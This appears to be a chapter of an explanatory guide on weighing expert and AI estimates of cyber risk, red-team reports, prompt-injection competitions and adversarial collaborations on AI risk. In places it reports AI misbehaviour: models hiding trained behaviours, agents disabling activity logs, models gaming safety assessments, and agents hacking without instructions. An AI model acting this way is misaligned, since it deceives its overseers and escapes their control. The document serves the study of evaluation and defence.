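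This is good evidence that language models can estimate a missing test score. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate how often a criminal gang succeeds, which nobody has measured. To get closer to that question, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the SaferAI studies. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's panel was an average of 5 percentage points from group A. But groups A and B were 16.6 points apart, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from group B. It therefore took one side in a dispute between humans, without showing which side was right. (Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's December study, so this wasn't an entirely independent check.)

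Always adjusting simulated panels' estimates in the same direction won't correct them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower estimates than the humans, and *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models rated cybersecurity risks lower than people did. But Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the human panel of how much highly capable AI would increase the number of attackers and the number of attacks by each.

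A simulated panel of five also provides far fewer than five independent opinions. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one model different personalities, its estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after it was given a summary of the panel's views. Two different models given the same personality still differed by 4.4 points after the summary. If the bank wants a second opinion from a machine, it should ask a different model, because giving the same model another personality adds very little.

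The main advantage of simulated panels is that the bank can run them again. In the ransomware study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both gave strangely low figures for ransom payments. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but the written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures, which gives $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening nine busy specialists to fix a badly worded question would have been much harder.

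In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed who should supply such estimates. They considered human experts the most valid source but noted that few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack, and they weren't sure that superforecasters could judge such technical questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that using language models is circular, because the systems making the estimates are much like the ones being assessed. A model that recognises a safety assessment might give whatever answer suits it. Officials may also be reluctant to rely on a machine's estimate, even if it is as accurate as a person's. Jackson and colleagues favour combining human and model estimates, with humans checking the models. Several of them work at SaferAI, so they were partly assessing their own organisation's approach.

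### What would a good test question be?

Both human and simulated experts should be tested on questions that can show whether they are any good. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used Cooke's model, describes the ideal test question as one whose answer nobody knows when the experts respond but which will be known later. Experts can't look up the answer to such a question, and a language model can't have memorised it. The test question should also be similar to the one the experts are needed to answer. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, for example, the organisers tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about future ones.

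The bank could similarly have somebody try 200 hostile e-mails on a copy of its agent, keep the results secret, and ask each consultant how many got through. It could repeat this with different agents, safeguards and kinds of attack, so that one surprise doesn't make every answer wrong. Someone who does well probably understands how agents like the bank's fail. But real attackers can choose their methods after seeing the defence, so the skill may not fully carry over to real attacks.

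The best test question for the dispute between groups A and B would come from an unpublished experiment in which some people try to write malware with AI and others try without it. The experts would predict how many succeed with AI and how many without. This would test whether an AI's ability to solve puzzles translates into useful help, which is what the groups disagreed about. The results still might not apply to criminals, who can spend months on the task, unlike laboratory volunteers.

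Good test questions are hardest to write about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. An organiser could ask experts how often an agent will switch off its activity log in 100 trials, but if the agent recognised the trials as tests, a correct answer would show little about how it would behave at the bank.

The evidence for Cooke's model can't fully resolve how to combine untested experts' estimates. When researchers set weights using some test questions and check them on others, they show that skill carries over between questions with known answers, usually on closely related subjects. They can't check whether it carries over to questions nobody can answer yet. In the tournament on existential risk, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to forecasters' views about 2100, so weighting them by their early scores would have done little to settle their disagreement.

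Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about rankings may matter more for some decisions than accurate totals. Ann might expect attacks on the agent to cause $1 million of damage and Ben $10 million, and no affordable exam is likely to settle the difference. But if both think that limiting which accounts the agent can open would prevent more of the damage than having a second AI model screen its e-mail, the bank knows which measure to pay for first.

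## What do red-team results prove about the testers and the system?

If Ann and Ben agree that the bank should limit which accounts its agent can open, the bank can make that change and then pay a tester to attack the restricted agent. The tester's report will be evidence about both the agent and the tester, though it may be strong evidence about only one of them.

### Finding a flaw and finding nothing

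If Ben finds a message that makes the agent reveal a test account, and the bank's engineers get the same result when they send it themselves, the agent has a flaw. The engineers need to try it because a convincing report can describe a flaw that doesn't exist, as curl's maintainers learned. Ben has probably shown skill too, but how much depends on how many weaker testers would have found the same flaw. In the bank's week-long trial, competent candidates were four times as likely as others to find an exploit (a likelihood ratio of 4). The ratio would have been about 1 for the military computers of the 1970s, because every serious tiger team seemed to get into them.

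It is harder to know what to make of a tester who finds nothing. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its agent has a serious flaw, and that testers never report flaws that aren't there. After a clean report,

chance of a flaw = (prior chance × miss rate) ÷ (prior chance × miss rate + 1 − prior chance)

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a certain kind of flaw, and a red team reports finding none. If the team finds such flaws 90% of the time, it has a miss rate of 0.1, so the chance of a flaw falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 0.09. A team that finds them 20% of the time might write an identical report, but the chance would then fall only to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44.

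The bank often won't know whether it has hired a good team or a poor one. If it thinks the two are equally likely, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.31. This is higher than 0.27, the average of 0.09 for a good team and 0.44 for a poor one, because a clean report also lowers the chance that the team is good, from 50% to 38%.

A clean report from a good team can't fully offset a high initial chance of a flaw either. If the bank had put that chance at 0.9, perhaps because the agent was new and complicated, a clean report from the better team would lower it only to 0.47.

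### How much is a failed attack worth?

A report that lists 520 failed attacks sounds more reassuring than one that lists 20. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how reassuring it should be. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its agent obeys one hostile e-mail in 100 or only one in 200. If *n* e-mails all fail, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate is

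((1 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.005))^*n*

For 520 e-mails, the size of a public set of harmful prompts called AdvBench, the ratio is about 0.07, so a bank that started at 50% should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%. But if the question is whether the agent obeys one e-mail in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the same 520 failures give a ratio of 0.77 and lower the chance only to 44%. If the question is whether it obeys one in 10,000 or one in 20,000, they lower the chance only to 49%.

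A fixed set of prompts can therefore be good evidence about common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones. If an agent might fail either once in 100,000 tries or once in 200,000, even 100,000 unsuccessful attacks wouldn't halve the odds of the higher failure rate. The formula also assumes that the attempts are roughly independent, so 520 versions of one trick are much weaker evidence than 520 independent attempts.

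A skilled tester can provide the same evidence as a fixed set of prompts with far fewer attempts. Kaur imagines a procedure that would break 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable system as from a dangerous one. Getting evidence that strong from a fixed set would take about 4,400 prompts if the failure rate in question were one in 1,000. But if the procedure would break 85% of acceptable systems, even five clean results would be slightly weaker evidence than the single result in the first case. A bank that hires whoever claims the highest success rate may therefore get a tester who breaks everything and can't tell it which systems are dangerous. The percentages are invented and Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

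Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. In a set of 520 tests, the bank should expect about five failures at the higher rate and about three at the lower one. Seeing only one failure therefore favours the lower rate, and seeing none favours it more strongly. But the bank may not care much about the rate if one e-mail could empty an account. A single reproducible failure shows that this can happen, and unsuccessful attacks can't rule it out, however many there are.

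### Planting flaws

These calculations need the tester's detection rate, which isn't on a CV. The bank can measure it by asking an engineer to hide known flaws in a copy of the agent's software, then counting how many the tester finds. Karger and Schell did something similar when they hid a trap door in Multics to see whether anyone would notice.

Ten planted flaws are enough to distinguish a weak tester from a strong one, but they give only a rough estimate of skill. A tester who finds 20% of flaws on average has less than a 0.1% chance of finding seven or more of the ten, while one who finds 90% has about a 99% chance. If Ben finds seven, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

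The bank can also estimate how many real flaws remain. Suppose Ben finds seven of the ten planted flaws and 14 real ones. If the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 20 real flaws and he missed about six.

But real flaws may be much harder to find than planted ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) used more than 80 years of computing time to test eight fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. In 16 of the test programs, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs (85%) but none of the 50 real bugs that people had already reported. Bundt and colleagues think this is because most of the planted bugs were close to the route an ordinary input takes through the program, while the real ones were further away.

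A buyer who relied on the 85% detection rate would lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to 13% after a clean report. If the fuzzers' detection rate for real bugs was close to zero, that estimate should have stayed close to 50%. The 50 real bugs may have been unusually hard to find because they had survived in software that people had already tested and released, but buyers usually want to know about that kind of bug.

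Researchers plant a flaw in a language model by training it to misbehave. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. Its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat tools and 58% of the time with the best additional tool.

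Success varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded about 85% of the time if the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but only about 31% of the time if it had learned from example conversations. Success also depended on the behaviour. Using only chat tools, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. A bank that planted only one kind of flaw could therefore badly misjudge a tester. Sheshadri and colleagues gave every model a hidden behaviour and had the investigator always make ten guesses, so their figures don't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a normal model.

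Sometimes the planted flaw isn't really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If the other six had no flaw worth finding, the buyer would have recorded a detection rate of 54% for a perfect tester.

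### What a report has to state

A detection rate applies only to the conditions of the test, and those vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some gave testers 30 minutes and others two weeks. Some told testers to make the AI behave badly in any way they liked, while others named a particular risk.

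Feffer and colleagues then tested whether testers' instructions affect the results. They rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow them in 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Human testers might respond differently, but Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret results without seeing the instructions.

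A buyer should insist on at least the following.

| What the report should state | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| Access | A tester who can read the agent's code may find in an hour what an outsider misses in a week |
| Time | Two weeks without a break-in is better evidence than 30 minutes |
| Budget | A tester with money for 100 attempts will miss flaws that show up once in 1,000 |
| Scope | If the contract covers only e-mails, a clean report says nothing about an old password |
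| Stopping rule | A tester who stops at the first flaw has not looked for a second |
| Unsuccessful attempts | One success in three attempts is much more worrying than one in 3,000 |

A red-team report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent obeys one hostile e-mail in 500. There is about a 35% chance that all 520 e-mails in a batch will fail. If a developer runs three batches and publishes only the best one, the chance of reporting 520 attacks and no successes rises to 73%.

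Comparing two reports is harder still. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things, which they liken to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 2% chance of success, while one who tries it 100 times and counts any success as a win has an 87% chance. Testers may also use different standards for what counts as a success. So if Ann's firm reports a rate of 40% and Ben's reports 65%, the bank can't conclude that Ben's firm is better at attacking or that the system it attacked is weaker.

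Officials often can't get this information. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, notes that red teaming in industry often happens in confidential settings. The bank, however, is paying, so it can require the whole table in the contract.

Researchers had already complained about vague reports. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", and drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objected that testers focused too narrowly on technical flaws in the model. For the bank, that would mean testing the agent's replies thoroughly but never checking who can log in.

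### When other people test the defence

The person who designs a safeguard is usually the first to test it, but is badly placed to find its flaws. A study of image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture, became the standard example. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the program misidentifies it. In 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted several papers on how to prevent this.

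Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine of these defences that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the system but offered no mathematical proof. They defeated six completely and one partly, under the conditions each paper had set for itself. One defence's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the attacks they tried, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to zero.

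The attacks were strong evidence about both the defences and the people who broke them, who published their code so that others could check. They also gave a reason not to rely on credentials, since expert reviewers had accepted all nine papers.

The claims in the other two papers held up, although neither defence made a classifier secure. With one defence, the classifier still got 47% of attacked pictures right, and with the other it got 15%. The team had broken the other seven defences, and this high detection rate makes its failure to refute these two papers more informative. However, those seven shared a weakness that the team had set out to exploit and that the other two didn't have, so the team's detection rate for other kinds of weakness may have been lower.

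Athalye and colleagues advised designers to make specific, testable claims that state how accurate a system will be, which changes to the picture that accuracy holds against, and what the attacker is allowed to know. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that later work on language models found that defences with no reported failures often broke easily once attackers adapted to them. *Position* (2025) argues that progress has become even harder to measure since researchers moved to language models, because these have no single well-defined task to protect. A system's label for a picture of a cat is right or wrong, but people can disagree about whether an agent's reply to a customer did any harm.

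### What competitions measure

Public competitions attract far more independent testers than any bank could hire. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran two large public competitions in which entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one, and Dziemian and colleagues report on the other.

| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
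|---|---|---|
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Every model failed at least some of the time. In the competition with 464 entrants, the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the attempts and also about 88% of the successes. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) had found a similar pattern earlier, with about 15% of participants making about 80% of the attacks.

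Dziemian and colleagues take the concentration as a sign that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence, but the figures fit persistence just as well. On average, each of the top 50 made about 4,800 attempts and had about 150 successes, while each of the others made about 80 attempts and had two or three. If the same people led in both attempts and successes, both groups succeeded about three times in every 100 attempts. The number of successes alone can't show whether the leaders were more skilled. They may have been if they chose harder targets, or they may have kept going because they were good at it.

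A buyer who wants to hire from the leaderboard would learn more from which models each person broke. The organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models, succeeded against Opus. It also helps to know how much a person's successful attacks differed. One entrant supplied 63 nearly identical messages that worked in 21 scenarios, and these probably reflect a single good idea.

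The competition gave clearer evidence about the models. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with over 10,000 attempts against each, luck can't explain the gap. Anthropic had proposed the competition, and its model came out best. The result is less suspicious because the organisers hid the models' names from entrants.

The bank can't assume that its own agent would fail at the same rate. Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly what they had to make the agent do, and the organisers had asked companies to turn off extra filters. Real attackers usually have a harder time, but they can send several messages and build on the agent's replies, which the entrants couldn't. A rate of 0.5% isn't very low for an agent that reads e-mail all day. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than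 even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts.

Entrants also kept succeeding at a steady rate until the competition ended, so they had not run out of attacks when time was up. If the bank's testers are still finding flaws on the last afternoon, the bank should probably pay for another week.

Some attacks that had worked once failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same message, so a tester should report how often an attack worked. Someone who tries 200 messages that each have a 1% chance of working will probably get at least one success, but may need many more tries to get another.

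A large reward that nobody claims is evidence of security only if capable people tried to claim it. OpenAI raised its top bug bounty to nearly $172,000 in November 2026 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*), a month after Gray Swan relaunched its contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of its safeguards. Most had experience, but not everyone invited took part. The hours people spent on the attacks would be more informative than the number of invitations or the size of the prize.

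### When AI agents do the testing

AI agents can now do much of this work. In June 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) described the vulnerabilities that British government departments had found using the most advanced models. In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that teams using AI solved hacking challenges faster, although the best human team solved more of them. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

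A working exploit is still as good evidence of a flaw, whether a person or an AI agent found it, but it is now much weaker evidence of the tester's skill. In the week-long trial, 80% of competent testers and 20% of incompetent ones could find an exploit. If anyone can rent an agent that finds one 70% of the time, independently of what the tester finds, 94% of competent testers and 76% of incompetent ones will succeed. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to about 1.2, so a success raises the bank's confidence that a candidate is competent from 25% to only 29%, instead of 57%.

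The bank can recover some of that information by running the agent itself, fixing the flaws it finds, and then asking candidates to find others. This also avoids paying a consultant's rates for work the agent has already done. The remaining flaws will probably be harder to find, so even good testers will fail more often, and the bank may need to give them longer than a week.

An agent's detection rate is much easier to measure than a person's. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator agent 16 times on each of 56 models, which made 896 runs per set of tools. A bank could not afford to have a human team repeat a test that often, and the team would remember the planted flaws from the previous attempt.

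However, repeating a test with the same agent may add very little. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and the agent finds 90% of flaws. One clean run lowers that chance to about 9%. A second lowers it to about 1% if the agent's misses are independent, but if it misses the same flaws every time, the chance stays at 9% even after 100 runs. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete*, warns that people who all hunt for bugs with the same models will share the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which makes its money from human bug hunters, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Criminals who rely on the same models will also overlook the same flaws. A clean run is therefore quite good evidence that those criminals will fail too, but poor evidence about attackers who use a different model or search by hand.

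People still decide what the agent looks for. Feffer and colleagues got different success rates from the same attacker by changing only its instructions, so two banks that rent the same agent may get different results if they instruct it differently. People also have to decide which findings matter, as curl's maintainers did with the list from OSS Scanner.

A clean report also goes out of date when a better agent appears. Suppose the bank runs an agent in June that detects 58% of serious flaws, and the agent finds none. The chance that the system has a serious flaw falls from 50% to 30%. In September, a company releases an agent that detects 90%. If the bank runs the new agent and it also finds none, the chance falls to about 4%, assuming that the two agents' misses are independent. If the bank doesn't run it, the chance stays at 30%, but criminals who rent the new agent are now much more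 likely to find the flaw if it exists.

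## What happens when opponents design a test together?

If the newest AI agent attacks the bank's system and finds nothing, Ann and Ben can still disagree about what that shows. Ann can take it as a sign that the system is secure, while Ben complains that a real criminal would have had more time. They would find this harder if they had designed the attack together and each had written down beforehand what a clean result would mean. Psychologists call a study like that an adversarial collaboration. A typical one has five steps:

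1. Each side describes the other's view until the other accepts the description as fair.
2. They agree on a test. Each side predicts the result, says which results would change its mind, and explains how it would interpret a result it didn't expect.
3. A neutral arbiter runs the test, keeps the data and settles arguments about details.
4. Each side may propose one more test after seeing the results.
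5. They publish together, with separate comments on whatever they still dispute.

Daniel Kahneman wrote the original protocol, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) revised it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* after trying it on a dispute of their own. In their version, the arbiter may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating, so a loser can't block publication. They believed the method was new, but a few months later an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

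### The quarrel over Linda

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a question involving an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. In an earlier study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people made the mistake because Linda resembles a feminist. Hertwig thought it would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description, and if they avoided ambiguous wording. Even the word "and" can be ambiguous, since "friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues.

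Hertwig suggested the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that it would remove the error, but Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. The table shows the average estimates, each from a different group of students.

| Out of 100 people like Linda | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
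| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction came true in the first experiment, in which the students also had to estimate the number of high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed leaving the teachers out, and with his wording the error vanished. Kahneman wrote that this completely surprised him. In his own follow-up, he added five other categories, and the error came back.

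Kahneman and Hertwig ended up agreeing that extra categories make people compare the options, but not about what happens in people's heads when they do. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig thought it was too early to say, and pointed out that the extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers while hardly changing the one for bank tellers who "are feminists". *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a later replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, found the error with Linda but not with a second character, James, and found no support for the idea that ambiguity causes it.

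A novice who had read only the two sides' earlier articles would have seen clever professors answering each other's points. The joint study showed that each side could make a risky prediction, and that each was wrong at least once. Both sides had agreed that a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists", would remove the error, but it didn't in the first experiment.

### Two theories of consciousness

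In 2025 *Nature* published a much larger adversarial collaboration, in which the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters locate it mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions, and neutral laboratories measured the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters, each shown for up to 1.5 seconds.

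| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents the picture | The front as well as the back | The back, with the front adding nothing | The front represented the kind of picture but not which way it faced |
| When the activity occurs | In bursts, when the picture appears and when it disappears | For as long as the picture is visible | Lasting activity at the back, and almost no burst at the end |
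| Which areas synchronise | The front with visual areas | Areas at the back with each other, throughout | The front with visual areas, and no lasting synchrony at the back |

Both theories therefore had a clear failure, and their leading supporters kept them anyway. The most bitter quarrel began in 2023, after the consortium announced early results. In an open letter, 124 researchers called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news reports had made the theory look like a proven leader, even though the experiment hadn't tested its central claims. Some scientists who doubted the theory still thought the label was unfair.

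The critics had a point about the test, whether or not the label was fair. If a prediction would come true whether or not a theory's central claim is right, its success has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if the opponents agreed on it carefully. An official who sponsors a joint test should therefore ask someone outside both camps whether it bears on the main dispute.

### A joint study of AI risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough with each other's arguments. So the institute tried the method on the danger from AI, bringing 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues)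 describes the results.

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the 11 "concerned" participants to give at least 10%. They found these participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. In both groups they looked for people who seemed collaborative.

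The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Start | End |
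|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement overstates how persuasive the discussion was. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

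The groups agreed more than those figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned gave 40%. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

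One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* commented that the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence that the case for high risk is weak. The reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, while people who work on AI safety may see their work as among the most important in history. The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on records from short-term questions, and superforecasters later turned out to have underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

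### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's forecasts, and the organisers turned the most promising into questions. Nearly all were about what would happen by 2030. The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. The last two columns show the chance of catastrophe that each group would give if the event happened and if it didn't. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row needn't be exactly consistent.

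| Event by 2030 | Its chance: concerned / sceptics | Risk if it happens / if not: concerned | Risk if it happens / if not: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
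| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, obtain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The most informative question with a 2030 deadline, for each group, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. The question doesn't help an official much, though, because they would still need to know which group's experts to watch.

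The question about evaluators was the best at narrowing the gap between the groups, and even that one wouldn't do much. Take two participants whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk at 22.9% and Blake put it at 0.2%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would be 19.2. Yael thought the finding had a 31.5% chance and Blake thought 15%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22.2%. On that basis,

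expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about 1 point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap.

Even this depends on using the combined probability. If Yael's own figure of 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael's forecast already allows for both outcomes. The gap shrinks on average only if Yael overestimates the chance that evaluators will find something.

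### What has happened since

Most of these questions stay open until 2030, but AI seems to have already met the condition about mathematics. The list of problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026, though under the study's rules a panel of experts decides whether AI supplied the key parts of a solution. The sceptics had thought such a success twice as likely as the concerned had, so it gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of their forecast. But someone can be right about how capable AI will become and wrong about how dangerous it is. The result has almost no bearing on the main dispute, since both groups had said it would hardly change their estimates of the risk.

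The question about disabling a power-seeking system is harder to score. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking without instructions, which seems to describe what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But for the answer to be yes, the developer must also have tried to disable or destroy the system, and people could argue about whether stopping some running copies of a model counts. If it does, the likelihood ratio is 6 in favour of the concerned group's forecast. The hack doesn't settle the question about evaluators, because an evaluator would have to conclude that AI can do all three things on the list.

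Another question was whether AI would beat a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned put the probability at 33% and the sceptics put it at 19%. Several AI systems had already roughly matched superforecasters by July 2026, so the concerned will probably score better on that question.

### What the method shows about an adviser

If the bank asks Ann what would change her mind about the agent and she can't think of anything, that is a bad sign. But she could easily name something that will almost certainly never happen, so the bank should also ask how likely she thinks it is and how much it would change her estimate of the risk. A low probability can be an honest answer. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

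People are also not very good at predicting how they would react. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group what they would think if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Participants also often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but several later lowered them because politicians had started paying attention. The bank should therefore write down how Ann says she would react and check later whether she did.

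Designing a test together can also check whether Ben understands Ann's view. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that both groups summarised each other's arguments well, but they never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics. A reader of the institute's summary also noticed that the sceptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. It would be fairer for Ann to grade Ben's summary herself. He should give it in conversation, because a language model could write a good one for him.

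The biggest weakness is selection. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in such projects, and 29 replied. Most said the work was harder than usual but of high quality, with few serious conflicts. They rarely gave up their theories, and one said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." But nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey can't show how often the method fails. An adviser who agrees to take part shows some willingness to be proved wrong, but one who declines may be afraid of losing, busy, or bound by a confidentiality agreement.

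Full adversarial collaborations on AI security still seem to be rare. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, but each company ran its own tests. That November the forecasters behind *AI 2027* and two prominent critics of such scenarios, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published a joint essay on what they agree about. The essay shows which claims aren't in dispute, but it didn't include an experiment. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments about AI risk using podcast interviews, and suggests that this gives bystanders much of what a long collaboration would. That may well be true of the arguments, but podcast guests don't usually have to say what would change their minds.

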